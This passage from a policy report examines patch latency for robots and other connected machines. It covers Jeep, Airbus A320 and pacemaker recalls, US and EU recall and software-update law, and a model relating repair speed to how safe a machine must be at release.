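| 3 | 1,058,533 | 74.9% |
| 4 | 1,134,759 | 80.3% |
| 5 (third quarter of 2016) | 1,359,882 | 96.2% |
| 6 | 1,391,145 | 98.4% |
| 7 | 1,397,612 | 98.8% |

The first figure is impressive because the company had started notifying owners only five weeks before the quarter ended. The jump from 80% to 96% a year later is odd for repairs done by hand, and FCA US may have changed how it delivered or counted the fixes. Fixes sent by post on a USB stick are hard to count anyway, because the maker may not know whether the owner plugged it in.

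Mailing the stick also created a security risk, because a criminal could mail a convincing imitation and owners who had learned to trust such parcels might install whatever was on it. NHTSA concluded that the recall had fixed the vulnerability the researchers used, and it ended its investigation in January 2016, SC Magazine reported. It had also checked similar radios in other companies' cars and found that they were not vulnerable.

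### The Airbus A320 in November 2025

On 30 October 2025 the nose of a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark dropped without a command from the pilots. The crew diverted to Tampa, where at least 15 people went to hospital. Airbus traced the likely cause to one of the computers that move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. When that computer ran a recent version of its software, intense solar radiation could corrupt data the flight controls depended on.

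On 28 November Airbus told airlines to act immediately, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued an emergency airworthiness directive, a legally binding order about a type of aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then issued its own. About 6,000 aircraft may have been affected. Once the EASA order took effect, an affected aircraft could not carry passengers until it had a safe computer. EASA allowed up to three flights without passengers to reach a maintenance site.

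For most aircraft the fix was to reload the previous version of the software, which took two or three hours. Some older aircraft needed a different computer. Airlines cancelled dozens of flights in Japan and Australia. More than 98% of the fleet was ready three days after the directive, and by 1 December Airbus had fewer than 100 aircraft left to modify.

The full delay was longer, because the aircraft kept carrying passengers during the 29 days Airbus took to find the cause. This may have been unavoidable, since grounding 6,000 aircraft over one unexplained drop in altitude would have been unreasonable.

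Returning to the old software also made the fix less risky, because it had already flown on many aircraft and engineers knew how it behaved. However, it meant giving up whatever the newer version had improved. A maker that has just released its first model for a robot has no earlier version with a long record to return to.

### Pacemakers in 2017

In August 2016 the security company MedSec and the investment firm Muddy Waters, which had bet that St. Jude Medical's share price would fall, announced that they had found flaws in St. Jude's heart devices. Someone within radio range of a patient might be able to drain a pacemaker's battery or change its pacing.

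The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved new firmware a year later, in August 2017, after Abbott had bought St. Jude. The FDA treated the update as a recall of about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States, all of which stayed implanted. An update in January 2017 had dealt with a related weakness in the bedside transmitters that relay data from the implants.

A patient had to visit a clinic, where staff held a programming device near the implant for about three minutes. During the update, the pacemaker kept the heart going in a basic mode at 67 beats a minute. The FDA published failure rates from the company's earlier firmware updates, which allow a rough estimate for the whole group:

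| Possible failure | Rate | Expected number if all 465,000 patients had the update |
|---|---|---|
| Update incomplete, old firmware reloads | 0.161% | About 750 |
| Pacemaker loses its settings | 0.023% | About 107 |
| Pacemaker stops working completely | 0.003% | About 14 |

The FDA knew of no attack on a patient. A 0.003% chance of a failed update is about 1 in 33,000. If a failed update and an attack did equal harm, updating would make sense only for a patient whose chance of being attacked over the device's remaining life was higher than that. But a failure in the clinic is less dangerous because staff can respond immediately. For patients who depend on constant pacing, the FDA suggested updating where temporary pacing and a replacement pacemaker were available.

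The agency advised patients and doctors to discuss the update at the next regular visit and advised against replacing pacemakers as a precaution. Many patients have only one or two check-ups a year, so this advice could add many months to the delay. But spreading the updates over thousands of appointments also worked like a staged rollout. If the new firmware had failed far more often than expected, doctors would have found out after a few hundred updates.

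### The three cases compared

| | Jeep, 2015 | Airbus A320, 2025 | Pacemakers, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 1.4 million | About 6,000 | About 465,000 in the US |
| Who could order action | NHTSA, though the maker filed first | EASA, the FAA and other aviation authorities | FDA, though the maker acted voluntarily |
| Immediate protection | Block in the mobile network | No passenger flights without the fix | Very little for the implant itself |
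| How the fix travelled | USB stick, download or dealer | Technicians at airports | Clinic visit |
| Time | 18 months to the recall, then about a year to pass 90% | 29 days to the directive, then 3 days to pass 98% | A year to approval, then until a clinic visit |
| Main risk of the fix | Fake USB sticks or a failed installation | Loss of the newer version's improvements | Small chance that the pacemaker fails |

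The A320 fix spread by far the fastest, although technicians had to visit every aircraft. In three days it reached a level that Tesla's over-the-air Autopilot update took about a year to reach. The ban on flying passengers in unfixed aircraft mattered more than wireless delivery. Airlines lose money every hour an aircraft is grounded, and they employ or hire mechanics who can do the work, whereas drivers can keep driving without an update.

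A ban works only if people can do without the machine for a while. Nobody could tell patients to stop using their pacemakers, so doctors had to weigh the risk of the flaw against the risk of the repair. Most household robots are more like the aircraft, since a family can sweep its own floor for a week, but a robot that helps a disabled person out of bed is closer to the pacemaker.

### Who could order a robot recall

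In the United States, the answer depends on what the robot is for and who buys it.

| Robot | Agency | Power | Important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household vacuum or humanoid | Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) | Can order repair, replacement or refund after a hearing | Covers risk of injury, not spying through a camera |
| Surgical robot or powered patient lift | FDA | Can order a recall if serious injury or death is reasonably likely | Covers only medical devices |
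| Robotaxi | NHTSA | Can order a recall | Probably doesn't cover robots built for pavements |
| Factory or warehouse robot | Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) | Can fine an employer and require it to correct a hazard | Can't make the manufacturer repair robots elsewhere |

The largest gap in US recall powers is in workplaces. The CPSC covers products that consumers buy or use, which generally excludes a robot arm made only for factories. If that arm has a flaw that injures a worker in Ohio, OSHA can make the employer put up a barrier, but no agency can clearly make the manufacturer fix the same arm in 500 other factories. The manufacturer may do so anyway, to keep its customers and avoid lawsuits. In the European Union, national authorities can order recalls of workplace machinery as well as consumer products.

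Recall rules cover household robots better, at least on paper. A company that learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard must tell the CPSC within 24 hours, a shorter deadline than carmakers have. But if the company resists a recall, the hearing can take many months unless the commission persuades a court that the danger is imminent.

The clearest robot recalls of 2025 and 2026 were of robotaxis. NHTSA's annual report lists Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, for 2025, and Waymo issued recalls involving flooding and freeways in 2026. No US agency appears to have announced a recall of a humanoid, robot vacuum or warehouse robot for unsafe software in those two years. Recalls of household robots have tended to be for electrical faults, as with Aiper's pool-cleaning robots in 2023, which could overheat.

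The absence of software recalls for these robots is weak evidence that they are safe. The 2025 Unitree flaw let a stranger take control of a walking robot, and a comparable flaw in a car led to the recall of 1.4 million vehicles within three days of the researchers' report.

### What robots in homes and workplaces lack

Each of the three recalls depended on arrangements that had existed for decades before the flaw.

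| Machine | List of owners | Scheduled maintenance | Trained operator | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | State registration | Common but mostly optional | Licensed driver | Complaints, claims and some mandatory crash reports |
| Airliner | National register | Required by law | Licensed pilots and mechanics | Required by law |
| Pacemaker | Makers must be able to trace patients | Regular check-ups | Clinic staff | Required of makers and hospitals |
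| Workplace robot | Maker's sales records | Depends on the employer | Depends on the employer | Employers report severe injuries |
| Household robot | Voluntary registration or an app account | Usually none | None | Mostly voluntary complaints |

Recalls of car accessories illustrate what happens without a register. From 2021 to 2024, the average completion rate for vehicle recalls was above 60% every year. Eleven of the twelve yearly averages in NHTSA's annual report for child seats, tyres and other equipment were below 40%. NHTSA attributes the difference mainly to vehicle registration. Much like a household robot, a child seat is cheap, changes hands informally and may spend years in storage.

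A register also gives someone other than the maker a reason to contact the owner. According to 网通社, NHTSA head Jonathan Morrison said notices from state motor vehicle departments sometimes raise repair rates to two or three times the level that makers' notices achieve alone. In November 2026 NHTSA offered $1.5 million to help states improve recall notices (Garner-Bunch, 2026, *NHTSA funding could help truck owners catch safety recalls sooner*). Owners of robot vacuums have no registration to renew, so there is no equivalent occasion to remind them.

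Unlike a child seat, a connected robot can show a recall notice from its maker on a screen or play it through a speaker. The notice reaches whoever has the robot now, including someone who bought it second-hand. For offline robots, shops and repairers could help reach owners. Makers of cars with defective Takata air bags worked with insurers, independent garages and state agencies, and contacted owners at least monthly. GAO found that they eventually repaired almost 80% of the cars. A robot company with 30 employees could hardly run such a campaign.

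The lack of scheduled maintenance matters most when a fix is risky to install. A pacemaker patient gets the update with a nurse in the room, whereas a household robot may install one unattended overnight. That is fine for a vacuum, but a robot that lifts people would be safer if a technician supervised the update and tested the robot with a weighted dummy before anyone relied on it. Hospitals could add this to their existing equipment checks, but private homes would need a visiting service, which the maker would have to include in the price.

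Training is easier to arrange at work than at home. An employer can name one person on each shift who knows how to stop the robot, read a recall notice and check the software version. A household can't be expected to do the same, so the maker has to write the notice for someone who has never read the manual. An instruction such as "Do not let the robot carry hot drinks until you see version 4.2" is more useful than a description of the fault.

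Incident reporting affects how soon a maker learns of a danger and can start fixing it. US employers must report a worker's death within eight hours and an amputation or hospital stay within 24 hours, but nobody has to include the robot's software version. Near misses usually go unreported, although they are the best early warning of a learned behaviour that will eventually hurt someone.

Suppose a maker has sold 20,000 household robots, and a flaw causes one robot in 10,000 to injure someone each year, or two injuries a year in total. If one injured person in 20 tells the maker or the CPSC, the first report will take ten years to arrive on average. If everyone reported, the average wait would be six months.

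## Rules that require fixes and rules that delay them

Once a maker learns of a dangerous flaw, the law can require it to repair the flaw, usually quickly. This duty to fix can conflict with a duty to get approval, which requires the maker to have a change checked before machines run it. Unitree's slow response in 2025 is a good argument for a duty to fix, and the Jeep update that cut power on the road is a good argument for checking changes first.

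US rules require manufacturers to fix safety flaws in road vehicles through recalls, but there is no general requirement to get new software approved first. Waymo could therefore start installing its school-bus update six days after deciding on it. If the update had needed advance approval, it might have been delayed while cars kept passing school buses.

Many of the European Union's rules on both sides are only now taking effect:

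| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act: reports of attacks and severe incidents |
| 9 December 2026 | Product Liability Directive, for products placed on the market after this date |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation |
| 11 December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act: main duties |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act: high-risk AI built into products other than machinery |

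### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that connect to a device or network. It also covers any remote processing by the maker that the product needs to function, so the cloud services behind DJI's vacuums and Unitree's robots would probably count. The official text on EUR-Lex requires makers to "address and remediate vulnerabilities without delay", in proportion to the risk, but doesn't set a number of days for the fix.

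The duty lasts for a support period that must reflect how long people can expect to use the product. The minimum is five years, unless the product's expected life is shorter. A factory robot built to last 15 years should therefore get fixes for about that long. Each security update must stay available for at least ten years, which would help someone who takes a robot out of storage.

Several other duties address problems that robot owners have already had. After releasing a fix, the maker must publish which products had the flaw and how to repair them, which Unitree did not do. It must also have a disclosure policy and a contact address, so Hypershell could no longer turn researchers away. Automatic updates must be on by default where they suit the product, though owners can postpone them or opt out. A maker that is shutting down must warn its users and the authorities, but nobody has to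 take over its updates.

Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from the EU's cybersecurity agency, gives three deadlines:

- an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the attacks
- a fuller notification within 72 hours of learning about them
- a final report within 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure is available

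The last deadline starts when the fix is available, so a maker that takes a year to write a patch can still meet all three. For severe security incidents, the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notification.

A flaw that nobody is known to have exploited doesn't have to be reported. Unitree's 2025 Bluetooth flaw, which only researchers are known to have exploited, probably wouldn't have to be reported either. The reporting duty covers products already in use and, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, continues after support ends.

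Until 11 December 2027, a maker may have to report an attack within a day without having any duty under the EU Cyber Resilience Act to fix the flaw. The Act's main duties don't cover units placed on the market before that date unless someone substantially modifies them later. A robot sold in November 2027 could have fewer guarantees than an identical one sold a few weeks later. The rule might also discourage makers from sending large updates to older machines. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the European Commission's guidance, suggests the burden is limited, because modifying an older product doesn't oblige the maker to bring all of it up to the new standard.

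The Act excludes road vehicles that need EU type approval, medical devices and certified aviation products, which have their own rules. Most hobby drones don't need aviation certification, so they appear to be covered.

The Act also covers only cybersecurity. If a robot fails to detect a kneeling worker, the Act requires its maker to fix the flaw only if an attacker can exploit it. Machinery law or general product-safety law has to cover other safety flaws. A flaw that lets a specially designed image fool the robot's camera is more likely to fall under the Act, because its introductory text lists adversarial attacks among the risks that makers of high-risk AI systems should assess.

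### Liability for a missing update

Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, a maker can be liable to compensate someone injured by a product that lacked a software update needed to keep it safe, if supplying that update was within the maker's control. The directive doesn't require makers to issue updates. Unlike the Cyber Resilience Act, it covers harmful learned behaviour as well as security flaws, and it applies to cars and medical devices.

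Liability can outlast the support period. For example, a household robot sold in January 2028 with five years of support might injure someone in 2035 because of a flaw that its maker never patched. The claim would fall within the directive's usual ten-year limit. If the maker could still have sent an update, it may well lose even if it argues that support had ended, because the directive's definition of control includes the ability to supply updates.

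The maker has a better defence if it supplied the update and the owner didn't install it. A product also isn't defective merely because a better version exists. Courts can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and may presume a defect if it refuses. Records of when each robot received each version could therefore determine the outcome of a case.

It is less clear whether the maker is liable if someone is injured while it waits for approval to send a fix. The directive excuses defects that result from complying with legal requirements, but a court could reasonably ask why the maker didn't restrict the robot in the meantime.

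### US medical devices

US law specifically requires medical device makers to fix vulnerabilities. Since March 2023, a company seeking FDA permission to sell a device with software that can connect to the internet has had to submit a plan for finding and fixing them. The company must fix known, unacceptable vulnerabilities on a regular schedule, and critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks as soon as possible.

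The FDA's 2016 guidance is unusual in giving a number of days. If a vulnerability poses an uncontrolled risk, the maker should tell customers within 30 days and distribute a fix within 60. The guidance isn't binding, but a maker that meets both targets can avoid filing a formal report with the FDA if it belongs to an information-sharing group and nobody has been seriously harmed.

The FDA also avoids delaying most security patches. A change made only to strengthen cybersecurity usually needs no new review, as long as the company has checked that it doesn't affect how the device works. The 2017 pacemaker firmware update did go through FDA approval, which shows that the exception has limits when a patch could stop a heart device.

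### Software approval for cars

Two United Nations regulations impose both duties for the same car. The EU has applied these regulations to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024.

Under UN Regulation 155, which contains the duty to fix, a carmaker must have a certified system for managing cybersecurity, deal with threats "within a reasonable timeframe", and report to the approval authority at least once a year. UN Regulation 156, which governs software changes, requires a software update management system with documented procedures for deciding which cars an update suits, testing it, recording it and telling owners. If an over-the-air update fails, the car must return to its previous software or enter a safe state. An authority audits the carmaker's procedures and certifies them for up to three years.

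Certification of the procedures doesn't approve every future update. For each one, the carmaker has to work out whether it affects anything the authority approved, such as steering or braking:

| Effect of the update | What the carmaker does | Version identifier |
|---|---|---|
| Approved characteristics stay the same | Records its assessment and sends the update | Can stay the same |
| Approved characteristics change, but the vehicle is still the same type | Gets the approval extended first | Changes |
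| The vehicle no longer fits its approved type | Gets a new type approval first | Changes |

An RXSWIN identifies the vehicle software approved under a UN regulation, where X is the regulation's number. Steering comes under Regulation 79, for example, so the approved steering software has an R79SWIN. An inspector can read the identifier from the car and check it against the approval.

The identifier is of little use for measuring patch latency. Two cars can have the same R79SWIN even though only one has the latest bug fix, if the fix didn't change the approved characteristics. The carmaker must keep a register of the exact software versions behind each identifier, but the public can't see it.

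This system is hard to apply to learned driving software. Retraining may change nearly every weight in a model without changing any approved characteristic, while a small adjustment may alter how the car steers in an emergency. The carmaker therefore has to test the new model to find out whether it needs approval.

China tightened its rules in February 2025. Carmakers must file over-the-air updates with the industry ministry before sending them, and if an update changes approved technical parameters, they must first have the vehicle's approval changed. They may not use updates to hide defects, and an update that fixes a safety defect must go through the recall system. NHTSA had made much the same demand of Tesla in 2021.

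In March 2025 three people died in a Xiaomi car that had been using driver assistance shortly before it crashed. The next month China's industry ministry told carmakers to test driver-assistance updates thoroughly, send them less often and stop trying out unfinished features on customers. A Chinese national standard similar to UN Regulation 156 has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026.

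Fewer and better-tested updates should mean fewer faults like the Jeep's. But if each release requires a filing, a carmaker may be tempted to delay a small safety fix until the next large release. A faster process for updates that only fix a known hazard would reduce that temptation.

### Planning for changes before the sale

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which covers most factory and warehouse robots, requires a new conformity assessment for a substantially modified machine. A change made after the sale counts as substantial only if the maker didn't foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The change must also make further protection necessary, either guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

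Most repairs fall well short of a substantial modification. Whoever makes one takes on the manufacturer's duties, so a factory that retrains its own robots could become legally responsible for them. The regulation also requires a log of safety software versions, kept for five years after each upload, which could help show when a robot received a fix.

The Cyber Resilience Act has a separate test for substantial modification, based on whether a change alters the product's intended purpose or affects its compliance with the security requirements. A patch that only reduces security risk normally needs no new assessment. But according to Addleshaw Goddard, under the Commission's July 2026 guidance even a security update can be a substantial modification if it introduces unforeseen risks, for example by adding an interface that outsiders can reach. The European Commission's *Commission publishes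 new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* notes that the guidance is non-binding.

The European Commission still has to write the requirements for high-risk AI in machines, which will be solely in the Machinery Regulation under a law published in July 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* by KAN, a German body that works on safety standards. For other products, CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* reported in June 2026 that EU officials were still preparing guidelines on substantial modification under the AI Act.

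US medical-device law already has a method for approving changes to a model in advance, called a predetermined change control plan. The company submits it with the device, and it has three parts:

1. a description of the planned changes, such as retraining on images from new hospitals
2. a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each new version, including the results it must achieve
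3. an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and how the company will control those risks

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company doesn't need another submission to release a version that stays within it. The device must keep its intended use, and the company can't release a version under the plan if it fails the agreed tests.

A plan works best for failures that a company can roughly foresee. The company may not know that its robot will overlook kneeling people, but it can expect the robot to detect some group of people or objects poorly. It can't plan as easily for a fault that requires a different camera or a new kind of model.

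### One urgent change under two regimes

Suppose a company uses the same obstacle-avoidance model in a warehouse robot sold in Germany and a patient-lifting robot sold in the United States. In 2028 the company discovers that the model often fails to detect kneeling people. Engineers need 21 days to retrain and test the model.

In Germany, machinery law requires the company to correct the fault and warn the authorities if the robots are dangerous. On the first day, the company can tell warehouses to slow the robots down. If the new model detects kneeling people and does everything else as safely as before, it needs no new assessment, so the company can send it on day 21.

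But suppose the tests show that the new model detects forklifts later than the old one did. To compensate, the company adds a laser scanner and connects it to the safety control system. If the company hadn't planned for this, it is probably a substantial modification, and the company would have to reassess the robot, possibly with an independent testing body.

The company may have to involve that testing body even without the scanner. The regulation requires an independent assessment when a safety function has "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. It is debatable whether this includes a model whose weights stay fixed between updates. If it does, the company must tell the testing body about changes that could affect the certificate, at least before it builds new robots with those changes.

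In the United States, the timing depends mostly on whether the company prepared a change control plan. If the plan covers retraining on new images of people taken with the same cameras, the robots can have the fix on day 21. Without a plan, a change that could significantly affect safety generally needs a new submission. The FDA aims to decide the most common type of submission within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company's answers, so the fix might not go out until day 111 or later. The agency could move faster in an emergency.

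| Situation | Earliest release |
|---|---|
| Germany, retrained model only | Day 21 |
| Germany, unplanned scanner added | After a new assessment |
| United States, within an authorised plan | Day 21 |
| United States, new submission needed | About day 111 |

With 1,000 lifting robots working ten hours a day, the extra 90 days add 900,000 robot-hours of exposure. If an interim restriction prevents 90% of the danger, the wait is about as risky as 90,000 unrestricted hours. The review might catch a fault that the company's own tests missed, but the fault would have to be serious to justify even that much risk.

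If an attacker caused the same failure with a printed pattern on the floor, the Cyber Resilience Act would then apply to the German robots, and the company would have to report the weakness within 24 hours and fix it without delay. In the United States, the company might avoid a new submission by blocking the attack with a separate security measure, but retraining the model would still change how the robot detects people.

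### Does rapid discovery make certification pointless?

In July 2026 Mayoral-Vilches argued that AI has already undermined the Cyber Resilience Act. A maker has to show that its product meets the Act's requirements when it goes on sale, including that it has no known exploitable vulnerabilities. The product must be reassessed only if someone substantially modifies it. But an AI agent might find a serious flaw in a robot a week after it goes on sale, for about $100 an attempt. The robot would then be much easier to attack, although neither it nor its certificate had changed.

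Mayoral-Vilches thinks the Act can still work if AI agents merely find more flaws, because it never required perfect software and makers can set priorities and document them. He thinks it fails when attackers can use a flaw before makers can distribute a fix. Reports of exploitation would also lose their value if automated attacks became constant.

Mayoral-Vilches wants conformity to be assessed continuously. An AI agent would keep testing each product against current methods of attack and help fix the flaws it found, and a large improvement in attackers' abilities would trigger a new assessment. Mayoral-Vilches's company, Alias Robotics, sells the defensive agent used to demonstrate the proposal, so it would profit if the law required such agents.

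The best reply is that the Act's duties continue after the sale. Makers must test their products regularly throughout the support period and update their risk assessments. If they have reason to believe a product no longer meets the requirements, they must immediately correct, withdraw or recall it. The Commission's guidance, published in the same month as the critique, adds that repeating unchanged tests isn't enough. According to Orrick, makers must regularly review whether new threats or vulnerabilities call for different tests. A maker that ignored cheap AI tools for finding flaws would struggle to show that its tests were effective.

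The reporting duty requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw in someone's system without permission. Failed automated probes don't meet that test, even if there are thousands of them, so the worry about constant attacks also seems overstated. A single successful break-in does meet it, though it may be hard to detect on a robot that keeps poor records.

Mayoral-Vilches makes a stronger case about speed. Requiring fixes "without delay" doesn't ensure that they arrive before an attack, and a buyer could easily mistake a CE mark, the label that shows a product meets EU requirements, for evidence that it is secure today. For most products, the mark rests on the maker's own assessment. Owners would learn more from a public record of each model's latest secure version.

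Continuous certification wouldn't speed up the slow work of testing and installing a robot's new model. A defensive agent can also introduce vulnerabilities, as Mayoral-Vilches acknowledges, and its automatic changes might need approval too. Blocking a suspicious Bluetooth connection is unlikely to hurt anyone, but changing how a robot brakes could. A change control plan could let the agent block connections on its own but require engineers to test any change to the robot's movement.

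## How safe a machine must be before release if repair is slow

If a machine keeps operating without restrictions while a fix is delayed by testing, approval or the lack of a Wi-Fi connection, the only protection for people nearby is that the flaw rarely causes harm. A maker that repairs slowly therefore needs to release a safer machine. The pre-release safety margin is how much safer a machine is at release than it would need to be if its maker could fix flaws at once.

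### From latency to a safety target

Suppose a fleet has N units, each running u hours a day, and a flaw causes serious injuries at an average rate of h per operating hour. If the whole fleet runs with the flaw for L days after the maker recognises it, then

expected injuries after recognition = h × u × N × L.

L counts effective days at full exposure. As in the earlier exposure formula, it adds up S(t), the share of units still without the fix on day t, but it multiplies each day's share by r(t), the share of the danger that remains under any restriction:

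L = the sum of S(t) × r(t) over all days after recognition.

For example, engineers might take 42 days to prepare a fix. Once it is released, 80% of units install it immediately, 15% take 20 days on average and 5% take 300 days. Installation then adds 0.15 × 20 + 0.05 × 300 = 18 effective days, so L is 60. A restriction that prevents 90% of the danger can greatly reduce L, depending on when it starts and ends.

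| What the maker does | L in days |
|---|---|
| No restriction | 60 |
| No restriction, but the fix is ready in 21 days | 39 |
| Restriction from the first day, lifted for everyone when the fix comes out | 22 |
| Restriction from day 10 until each unit has the fix | 15 |
| Restriction from the first day until each unit has the fix | 6 |

Lifting the restriction for everyone on release day is a serious mistake here, because the slowest 5% of machines to update then run unrestricted for most of a year.

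If a fleet has 10,000 robots that each work eight hours a day, and L is 60 days, the exposure after recognition is 10,000 × 8 × 60 = 4.8 million hours. To keep expected serious injuries in that time to 0.1 or fewer, h must be no more than 0.1 ÷ 4.8 million, or about 2 serious injuries per 100 million hours. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 144 million test hours without a serious injury.

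| Units | L in days | Highest acceptable h, per 100 million hours | Failure-free test hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 60 | 2.1 | 144 million |
| 10,000 | 6 | 21 | 14.4 million |
| 100,000 | 60 | 0.21 | 1.44 billion |
| 100,000 | 6 | 2.1 | 144 million |

Cutting the patch latency L from 60 days to 6 reduces the required testing tenfold, while a fleet ten times as large needs ten times as much testing. A test with no failures puts an upper bound on the combined failure rate from all the machine's flaws, so the maker doesn't need separate test hours for each flaw.

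A fixed limit of 0.1 injuries for the whole fleet is debatable, because a fleet ten times as large does ten times as much useful work without putting each person near a robot in more danger. If the limit applied per robot, fleet size would not affect the calculation. The fleet-wide limit makes more sense for a regulator, which has to decide how much harm one company's mistake may do before anyone can correct it.

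### Injuries before anyone recognises the flaw

If it takes k injuries for the maker to recognise a flaw, those k people are hurt however fast the patch is. The expected total becomes

k + h × u × N × L.

At the highest acceptable rate in the first example, 10,000 robots would seriously injure someone about once every 600 days. If the maker recognises the flaw after one injury, the expected total is 1.1 serious injuries, and cutting L to 6 days lowers it only to 1.01.

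Repair speed matters much more for a flaw that causes harm often. At one injury per million hours, the first injury occurs after about 12 days on average, and a further 4.8 occur on average during a 60-day repair. A six-day repair would prevent about 4.3 of those. For very rare flaws, a maker gains more by recognising the danger before anyone is hurt than by repairing faster.

### Why testing alone cannot show the margin

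Running around the clock, 100 test robots would take 164 years to log 144 million hours. The fleet of 10,000 could log them in about five years of normal work, but by then the public would already have faced the risk the test was supposed to rule out. A larger fleet would take just as long, because it gathers hours faster but needs proportionally more of them. With a limit of 0.1 injuries, a fleet of any size takes 30 × L days.

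*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study by Kalra and Paddock, worked out the same problem for self-driving cars. In 2013, US road deaths came to 1.09 per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse would take 275 million miles without a death, or about 12.5 years for a fleet of 100 test cars. Measuring the rate itself to within 20% would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years, and would take longer still if the cars were safer.

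By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, nearly the shorter distance. But it did so by running a taxi service, and it changed the software repeatedly along the way. At 25 mph, the speed Kalra and Paddock assumed, those miles amount to about 11 million hours, less than a tenth of the 144 million in the robot example.

A maker can need less driving if it already has good reason to trust the car. According to *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022), 69 million miles without a death would be enough for someone who was already 90% confident that the car was a hundred times safer than the target. A participant in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, defends this approach as more realistic because nobody develops a car without taking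 many precautions first. However, the 90% confidence is difficult to justify. *CUBICS* (2026), which also calls mileage-based proof impractical for rare catastrophic failures, proposes estimating failure rates separately for each kind of situation to make better use of limited evidence.

### The argument for a larger margin

The case for requiring more safety before release when a company repairs slowly has four premises: machines will go on sale with undiscovered flaws, all units of a model share those flaws, repair takes time, and some of the harm is irreversible. Each premise can be disputed.

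Past experience strongly supports the premise that flaws remain. Bishop and colleagues (2022) cite two systems that had gone through expensive checks. Early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, add the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as cases where the safety assessment was badly wrong.

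Even modest doubt about an assessment matters a lot. In slides for a 2025 workshop, Strigini (2025) considers a system whose makers claim a 1 in 10 million chance of an accident per mission. If there is a 10% chance that their argument is mistaken, and the real risk could then be 1 in 100, the risk to plan for is

0.9 × 1/10,000,000 + 0.1 × 1/100 ≈ 1/1,000.

The doubt makes the risk about 10,000 times higher than the claim.

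However, a simple machine might have no dangerous software faults. Bishop and colleagues consider this plausible for the safety system of a vehicle in a mine or factory, which may only have to detect an obstacle and brake, but not for cars on public roads. Using AI agents to look for security flaws before release should also remove many elementary ones, but a search for default passwords won't reveal that a robot fails to detect kneeling people.

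Shared flaws are a reason to require larger safety margins, but sharing software also helps fleets become safer. One robot's near miss can lead to a fix for 10,000 others, whereas if all 10,000 ran different software, each one's flaws would have to be found separately. The other robots benefit only once they have the fix, so sharing helps fleets that are repaired quickly far more than those that are repaired slowly.

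In the example above, a prompt restriction helps as much as repairing ten times faster. But restrictions can fail, as Waymo's did in the Atlanta floods, so a maker should count a restriction towards L only if it can impose the restriction and has some evidence of how much danger this prevents.

Nobody disputes that death and many injuries are irreversible. But delaying a safe machine can also cost lives, and those deaths are irreversible too.

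### RAND's case against waiting

If the 10,000 machines are self-driving cars averaging 25 mph, they would drive 120 million miles in their 4.8 million hours. At the 2013 US rates, human drivers would cause about 1.3 deaths and 92 reported injuries over that distance. Keeping the self-driving cars off the road would leave people exposed to those risks, and a limit of 0.1 serious injuries would rule out cars far safer than human drivers.

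RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a model by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves that compares early and late introduction in 500 possible futures. In one comparison, cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035, and save about 1.1 million American lives by 2070. If the public instead waits until 2040 for nearly perfect cars, they save about 580,000 lives by 2070. Waiting did not save more lives in the long run in any of the 500 futures.

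Data from real driving now support part of this argument. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the US road-safety institute IIHS, covers about 50 million driverless miles. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The difference ranged from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo itself estimates that over 270 million miles, its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Many of those crashes would presumably have happened if the company had waited until its cars were nearly perfect.

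RAND's model nevertheless depends on the cars improving quickly once they are in use, so a maker that takes a year to fix a flaw would save fewer lives. A serious shared flaw could also turn the public against the whole technology. Kalra thinks the right standard is probably "somewhere in between" slightly better than average and nearly perfect. A company can also lose a great deal, as Cruise did when its driverless service never returned after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. RAND discloses that Kalra's husband co-founded Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, and states that he did not influence the research.

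Averages can hide a danger to particular people. In the same *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* discussion, a participant who had written a book on embodied AI safety argued that "risk hot-spots" matter a lot for public acceptance. The danger to workers in closed freeway lanes is one such hot-spot, and greater safety for passengers would hardly justify leaving the flaw unrepaired.

The argument against waiting is also much weaker for machines that replace something harmless. A robot that carries laundry upstairs may save its owner time, but it prevents few deaths. A reasonable rule would consider what people would do without the machine and allow more risk for a robotaxi than for a laundry robot.

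### Growing the fleet in steps

A maker can start with a few machines and add more as evidence accumulates. Bishop and colleagues (2022) calculate how much further operation an accident-free record can support, given how confident an assessor was before operation began that the machine had no dangerous faults. The assessor can be 95% confident of avoiding accidents for that further period, which the paper calls the confidence horizon.

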